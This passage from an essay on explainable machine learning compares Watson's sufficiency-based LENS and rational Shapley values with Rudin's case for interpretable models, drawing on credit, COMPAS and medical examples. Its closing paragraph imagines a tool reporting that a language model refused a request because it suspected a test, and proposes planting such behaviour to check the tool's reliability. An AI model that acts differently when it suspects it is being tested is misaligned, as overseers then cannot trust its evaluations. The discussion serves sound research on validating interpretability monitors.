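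Sufficiency is the probability of the prediction given the factor, and necessity is the probability of the factor given the prediction. At the first bank, every white applicant gets a loan, so "white" is sufficient for approval with probability 1. Two of the three approved types of applicant are white, so "white" is necessary for approval with probability 2/3. "Poor" is necessary for denial with probability 1 but sufficient with probability only 1/2, because poor white applicants are approved. "Black" has the same two values as "poor", while "poor and black" scores 1 on both, so the bank gives only half of the reason when it cites poverty.

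Their algorithm, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), samples cases, estimates the sufficiency of each factor and keeps those above a chosen threshold. From these it reports the ones the user prefers, such as those with the fewest conditions or the changes that are easiest to make. It then calculates their joint necessity, which is how much of the outcome they cover together. With exact probabilities, LENS finds all the factors that qualify and no others. When the probabilities are estimated from samples, no method with the same rate of false positives can find more.

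With a threshold of 0.9 and a preference for fewer conditions, LENS would report "poor and black" as the reason for Alice's denial, and both "white" and "wealthy" as routes to approval. The explanation still depends on who sets the preferences. If the bank ranked every financial factor above every racial one, LENS would report "wealthy" and drop "white", so wealth would again eclipse race.

The definition of necessity is open to dispute. Judea Pearl defines it causally, by whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the factor. In a talk on the method, Watson and colleagues defend their own definition with an example of 100 loan applicants, half of them graduates. The bank approves 5 graduates and 10 non-graduates. On their definition, the probability that a degree is necessary for approval is the share of approved applicants who have one, which is 5/15, or 1/3. Using the share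 of non-graduates who are rejected instead gives 40/50, or 4/5, which seems far too high when most successful applicants have no degree.

But their version also has a weakness. If 95% of applicants apply on a weekday and the day makes no difference, "weekday" is necessary for approval with probability 0.95. LENS would normally screen it out for low sufficiency, but the necessity score alone would mislead. Other researchers still prefer to define necessity by removal. For time series, *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) measures necessity as the probability that removing the selected stretches changes the prediction, given that those stretches alone preserve it.

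Watson and colleagues treat sufficiency as the main quantity in most applications, but some philosophers would put necessity first. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports an example from Peter Lipton in which either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow longer, but only at certain temperatures. Lipton prefers to cite the temperature because, unlike either mutation, it is necessary for the effect.

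### One framework for the existing tools

Watson and colleagues show that the main post-hoc tools all measure sufficiency in different ways. The average output v(S) in the Shapley formula is the probability of the prediction when the features in S keep their values, which is the sufficiency of S. A Shapley value is therefore the average sufficiency that a feature adds. For Alice's denial, sufficiency is 1/4 with nothing fixed, 1/2 with either feature fixed and 1 with both, so poverty and race each score ½(1/4) + ½(1/2) = 0.375. LENS would report the separate sufficiency figures, which the Shapley value doesn't show.

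The precision of a rule in Anchors is the rule's sufficiency for the original prediction. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that is sufficient for a different prediction. Pearl's probabilities of causation also fit the framework if one samples from the right hypothetical cases. His "necessity" then becomes the sufficiency of the factor's absence for the opposite outcome. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) relaxes sufficiency in another way, by treating a set of features as sufficient if fixing them keeps the average prediction within a chosen margin of the original.

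Watson and colleagues ran Anchors and LENS on 100 cases from a German credit dataset with a threshold of 0.9. Anchors fell below the threshold on 14% of the cases, which is near the failure rate of about 10% that its default settings allow. LENS never fell below it, because it discards any factor that measures below the threshold. LENS also found more sufficient sets of features than SHAP at every size, though SHAP isn't designed to find sufficient sets. For the vast majority of 50 people in an income dataset, LENS found less demanding changes than DiCE, a tool that generates varied counterfactuals.

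Another experiment concerned recourse, meaning what a person can do to reverse a decision. The credit model had rejected a 23-year-old man. When the researchers treated his features as independent, his options included a more skilled job, a 30-month loan instead of a 45-month one, and being 34 with different savings. They then added a structural causal model, so that a change in one feature carried through to the others. The lowest-cost option was now to be 24, at a cost of 0.07, whereas every option on the first list had cost at least 1. The new list also included being female. Causal knowledge changed the recommendation, but the example doesn't show how reliably any option would work, because it covers one applicant, relies on a causal graph that the researchers assumed for illustration, and sets the sufficiency threshold to zero.

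The authors concede that LENS needs a suitable distribution of cases to sample from, and that errors in that distribution can lead to poor explanations. LENS also has to check every subset of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have over a billion, so it can't work directly on the pixels of an image. They call this limit "a feature, not a bug", because people can't use an explanation with dozens of parts. For their spam experiments, they reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. They say post-hoc methods in general are unlikely to help much without a small set of intelligible variables like this. That is a large concession, because many black boxes are used in areas where nobody has found such a set.

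### Choosing the comparison group

SHAP measures contributions relative to the average prediction, so it can only explain why a case differs from that average. In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) gives the example of Ruth, whose predicted chance of getting a loan is 0.73 at a bank that requires 0.74. The average is 0.70, so SHAP would explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she didn't qualify.

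Watson keeps the Shapley formula but lets the user choose the comparison group. The user specifies the contrasting outcome, any features to hold fixed, and how the others may vary (marginally, conditionally or under interventions). He compares Ruth with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. On the log-odds scale, the length of her loan counts against her by 0.115, while the amount counts slightly in her favour, by 0.061. Her loan is about twice the typical length in this group, and she would rather change its terms than save more, so it makes sense for her to ask for a shorter loan. She would still have to rerun the model to check whether this would help, since each Shapley value is an average over many comparisons.

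When several groups are possible, the algorithm computes Shapley values for each and picks the group that gives the user's best action the highest expected utility. Watson adds this requirement, which he calls "rationality", to the four standard axioms and proves that only his method satisfies all five, provided the group isn't empty.

Watson shows how preferences can help with the example of Bert and Ernie, two diabetes patients with identical records. Bert can't give up bread, and Ernie can't give up meat. Watson stipulates that lowering either body mass index or blood pressure would be enough to improve their predictions. Using Bert's comparison group, body mass index scores 95 and blood pressure 29, which points to a low-fat diet. Using Ernie's, body mass index scores 43 and blood pressure 67, which points to a low-carbohydrate diet. If both routes really work, it is reasonable to show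 each man the one he can follow. But Watson computed these scores with the conditional version, and he says in the same paper that planning requires the interventional one.

His example from criminal justice is more troubling. COMPAS is a secret algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, so Watson trained a substitute model on data about roughly 12,000 people arrested in Florida. He compared the 264 defendants with the highest risk scores with 356 others who were 33 or younger and had at least one prior offence, but whose risk scores were in the bottom half. Under the marginal version, the gap between black and white defendants' scores for race was significantly larger in this comparison than in a comparison with everyone. Either comparison would advise a 21-year-old black defendant who is deciding whether to sue to go ahead. Watson prefers the scores from the narrower comparison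 because their expected reward is higher, but the defendant gains only confidence, since the decision is the same.

Watson anticipates the charge of confirmation bias. He replies that the group a user wants may be empty, that results from very small groups will be unstable and should fail severe tests, and that users have to state their choices openly. These replies don't fully address the COMPAS case, where the group had 356 members and Watson ran no test that accounted for a search through several groups. Openness helps most, because a critic can rerun the analysis with another group. The method is safest when the user fixes the question first and accepts whatever scores result, as in Ruth's case.

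### Explanation as a dialogue

If shortening the loan doesn't suit Ruth, she can compare herself with successful applicants who took longer loans, and continue from there. In his article on the field's conceptual challenges, Watson argues more generally that a good explanation is more of a process than a product. Dr Jill wants to understand the disease so she can spot it in future patients, while Jack wants to know what he can do about his own case. A tool that gives both the same fixed list of scores can't respond when the answer confuses them or raises a new question.

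Dialogue also deals with counterfactual eclipse more simply than utilities do. If Alice can ask "what if I were white?", a single query reveals the bank's discrimination, and Bob doesn't need to know how much she values a lawsuit.

The evidence on whether conversation helps in practice is mixed. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. Users of the conversational version understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much, and conversations powered by large language models made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. The explanation game checks for this by scoring Alice on whether she can predict the answers herself, and a conversational tool could test its users in the same way.

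Alice also has to think of the right question. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that she should get more than isolated answers. Suppose a bank tells Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, that he would have got his loan if he earned $35,000. He can't tell whether his income has no effect until it reaches exactly that figure, or whether $34,000 and an MBA would also be enough. Following Woodward, they say a satisfactory explanation needs both an equation that shows how the inputs produce the output, at least for cases near his, and the counterfactuals that the equation supports.

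Their own tool, CLEAR, fits such an equation and checks it against the model. For one person in an income dataset, the model's probability of high earnings was 0.26. Changing the person's status to married raised it to 0.57. The equation had predicted 0.61, so CLEAR reports an error of 0.04. This is an advantage over a counterfactual alone, though Mr Jones may not need the equation if he only wants one change that works.

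At Alice's bank the equation is denied = poor × black, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it shows the role of race even if she never asks about it. Equations for real models can be much too complicated for customers. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest that a bank might show them only a chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals. Someone then has to decide what to leave out, and if the bank decides, it could leave out race.

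## Rudin, other critics and defenders, and what explanations add to trust

Watson wants to repair post-hoc explanation, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks decisions about people's health or liberty shouldn't depend on it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly.

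### Rudin's argument

Rudin first argues that a post-hoc explanation, meaning a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, can never be wholly faithful, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten. That person could discover the mismatch by comparing the two outputs, but the models can also give the same output for different reasons.

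Rudin's main example is the prediction of reoffending. Most models use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. An imitation that predicts arrest for black defendants could therefore match many of a model's outputs while misrepresenting how it computes them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a secret risk score. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of bias. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

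Watson's own COMPAS example has the same weakness. He computed Shapley values for a substitute model, so they show how the substitute uses race, and COMPAS may work differently. The right test, under his causal standard, is whether the score would change if a defendant's file differed only in race, but running it requires access to COMPAS.

The premise about faithfulness holds for imitations, such as the ones LIME produces, but not for every post-hoc explanation. When Jill lowers the heart rate in Jack's file and reruns the model, she learns exactly what it does with both versions of the file, without imitating the rest of the model. Rudin objects to counterfactual explanations for other reasons, namely that the smallest change that flips a decision may differ from person to person, and that judges often have to weigh facts that aren't among the model's inputs. COMPAS, for instance, doesn't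 use the seriousness of the current crime.

Her criticism of heat maps is closer to Watson's. These maps highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". In Watson's terms, the map can't explain why the network chose one label rather than the other.

Rudin also denies that accuracy usually requires a black box, at least for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. The CORELS algorithm searches for the rule list f that minimises

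$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the n training cases that f gets wrong, size(f) is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules that predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one.

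The comparison shows that a secret score had no advantage over a public one, but it is weak evidence about complex models in general. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her other cases are more relevant. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, interpretable models did just as well.

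### Many good models

To explain why this happens so often, Rudin appeals to the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict an outcome about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001.

Such ties arise easily. Suppose two models disagree on 200 of 1,000 test cases with yes-or-no outcomes, and one is right in 110 of those cases and the other in the remaining 90. Their accuracy differs by two percentage points, but tossing a fair coin 200 times would give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The test can't reliably show which model is better, even though they disagree on a fifth of the cases.

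Rudin claims that a large Rashomon set probably contains an interpretable model. One can picture models as points in a space, with similar models close together. If the good models include a whole neighbourhood around a complicated one, they probably include a simpler one too. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noise makes this more likely. When outcomes are partly random, complex models generalise badly, so analysts turn to simpler families, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

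She limits this argument to noisy problems whose complex solutions have good simple approximations. Predicting reoffending or disease is noisy in her sense, because two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not, and she accepts that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language.

An interpretable model may exist but still be hard to find. Rudin's group has developed algorithms that list every good decision tree of limited size for a dataset, but they need a lot of time and memory. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate method that needs orders of magnitude less of both and regularly finds almost all of these trees. Experts can then choose a tree that fits what they know about the subject.

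Rashomon sets also limit what post-hoc explanations can tell us. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set. Another model with nearly the same accuracy may give the same feature a score of the opposite sign, or reject an applicant who followed advice based on the first model. But an interpretable model is also only one member of such a set. A defendant who reads the three CORELS rules knows why they predict his arrest, but not why the court used them rather than an equally accurate list that would have predicted no arrest. This is Räz's question about the choice of model, and a model's simplicity alone doesn't answer it.

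Rudin concludes with a possible legal rule that would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker version that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Watson and Floridi's replies

Watson and Floridi reply that nothing guarantees that the Rashomon set contains an interpretable model. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states roughly that an algorithm that does well on one class of problems must do badly on another.

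The theorem proves less than they need because it averages over all possible problems. If every pattern of outcomes is equally likely, a model can learn nothing from past patients about the next one, and it has an even chance of predicting a yes-or-no outcome correctly. Real datasets have regularities, and the dispute is about how often simple models can capture them. Rudin says only that large Rashomon sets "probably" contain interpretable models, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't contradict her.

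The reply is stronger for images and language. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. They show which parts matched, which is more than a heat map offers. They still explain much less than a three-rule list, because the network also learns its own measure of similarity and a user may not know why it judged two heads to be alike.

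Watson and Floridi also reply that secrecy would turn even a simple model into a black box for outsiders, because companies use intellectual property rights to keep their code from scrutiny. Rudin's own definition of a black box includes secret models, and COMPAS is her example. But Watson and Floridi treat secrecy as a fact that auditors have to work around for now, while Rudin wants to stop public bodies from buying secret models when open ones perform as well.

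Secrecy also damages Watson's alternative, because finding causes at the model level is easy only if the investigator can query the model freely. An outsider without that access has to build a substitute, which brings back the COMPAS problem. Watson and Floridi support independent auditors who would inspect code under non-disclosure agreements, which would help with both simple and complex models.

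Rudin complained that European data protection law didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on this in case C-203/22, which concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might suffice, which is close to what Watson asks for. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see. The EU's AI Act also gives a right to an explanation to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, but neither law requires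 the model to be interpretable.

Rudin and Watson disagree less about principle than about how often a black box is worth using. Rudin's proposed rule would allow one when no interpretable model performs as well, though she had never encountered such a case in high-stakes work. Watson and Floridi defend black boxes by arguing that performance may matter most for some important tasks. On either view, it makes sense to try an interpretable model first, and Rudin's reporting requirement would have people measure the Rashomon set instead of guessing about it. In his 2022 article on the field's conceptual challenges, Watson says he has little to add to the debate over accuracy and intelligibility.

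### Is explanation the right demand?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a black box problem. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. She also argues that they usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, which they can often achieve by other means. Watson can accept much of this. Stating the exact question an explanation should answer removes the vagueness, and an auditor can compare approval rates by race without explaining a single decision. But an applicant who wants to contest her own rejection needs to know what would have changed it, and she can't learn that from approval rates.

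John Zerilli and three co-authors argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a double standard. They say judges and doctors can't report the mental processes behind their decisions either, and often invent reasons afterwards. Watson and Floridi agree about people but think it makes sense to ask more of a model, because one can rerun it on the same file with one entry changed, which nobody can do with a judge. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, also rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

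Zerilli's later paper *Explaining machine learning decisions* defends post-hoc explanations more directly. It holds that an explanation can often show whether a decision is justified if it gives reasons in the everyday language of beliefs and goals and tracks the system's behaviour, even if it isn't faithful to the computation. But in Rudin's example, the explanation "because he is black" may track a model's behaviour quite well while wrongly implying that the model used race, which it never received as an input. Tracking therefore has to include how the model's output changes when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone.

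### A SHAP score of zero for the feature that matters

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, argue that SHAP is misleading even when it computes Shapley values exactly. One of their examples has two features and these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output, because changing x₂ makes no difference while x₁ is 1. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The score for x₁ is therefore ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0, and the score for x₂ is ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

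Their repair keeps the Shapley formula but changes what it averages. A set of features gets a value of 1 if fixing it guarantees the same prediction (or one close enough) and 0 otherwise. In this example, only the sets that include x₁ guarantee the prediction, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. This resembles the sufficiency measure in LENS with a threshold of 100%.

They compared the two kinds of score on 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits. Their measure of agreement between the rankings runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to about 0 on the digits, and they conclude that SHAP was misleading in almost all the tests.

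That conclusion assumes that their score is the correct one. The original zero for x₁ is also correct, but it measures something different. Fixing x₁ raises the average by 0.25 when x₂ is free and lowers it by 0.25 when x₂ is fixed, and these two effects cancel out. Their tool also checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so they acknowledge that its results may not match the model. The small example is still a serious problem for anyone who takes a score of zero to mean that the feature made no difference.

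### Explanations as hypotheses

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends approximate explanations in science. A feature attribution can suggest a hypothesis, for example about a disease, which researchers then test against other evidence. Scientists already learn from simplified models, so an explanation can be useful without describing every detail of the black box, as long as scientists state its limits and check it.

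This is a good defence of explanations as a source of ideas. But Oh assumes that the model is open to inspection and that the method does better than random attribution. The impossibility results of Bilodeau and colleagues show that the second assumption needs checking for each task. Oh's defence is also less useful to someone like Jack, who has to decide about treatment before anyone has run the follow-up study.

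### Why trust the explanation?

The inventors of LIME and SHAP presented their tools as a way to build trust in black boxes. Watson replies that this may only replace the problem of trusting the model with the problem of trusting the explanation. The model has at least performed well on data it didn't see in training. If an explanation has passed no comparable test, the user has less reason to believe it than to believe the prediction. Explaining the explanation would raise the same doubt, so Watson proposes subjecting explanations to severe tests.

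A tested explanation can reveal problems that a model's accuracy on held-out data does not. Watson describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as low risk. This was correct in the hospital's records, because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could have left asthmatic patients without the treatment that had saved earlier ones. Here a good explanation improves safety by lowering trust in the model. Rudin similarly concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that a network was reading the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word referred to the equipment, not the patient.

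Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine because it can hide a model's failure to work in new settings, as in the asthma case, and because it can impair decisions that clinicians and machines make together. Watson, Krutzinna and colleagues argue in *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms*, a 2019 *BMJ* article, that medicine has to rethink its approach to explanation to get the most from these models.

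Whether explanations improve the decisions people make with a model is an empirical question, and a rise in trust does not show that they do. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so she is correct 80 times. With explanations, she accepts 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. She now accepts 96 answers instead of 80, which a survey would record as a large gain in trust, but she is still correct 80 times and catches only two of the model's 20 errors instead of ten.

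The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how they are presented and interpreted. He and colleagues tested a conversational tool that raised trust without eliminating over-reliance. Dishonest developers can also design explanations to hide a model's bias. So an explanation should count in a system's favour only if it helps people tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

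Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, though Watson developed his argument for models that predict an outcome from a fixed set of inputs, so applying it here extends it. Suppose a tool translates a language model's internal activity into text and reports that the model refused a request because it suspected a test. Applying Watson's argument would mean asking what the contrast is (refusing rather than complying, for example) and whether suppressing the suspicion would have changed the response. It would also mean asking how often the tool reports suspicions that aren't there and how often it misses real ones. Researchers could estimate both rates on models in which they had planted the behaviour themselves. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes an approach closer to Rudin's by building in interpretability during training, but its explanations would need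 to pass the same tests.
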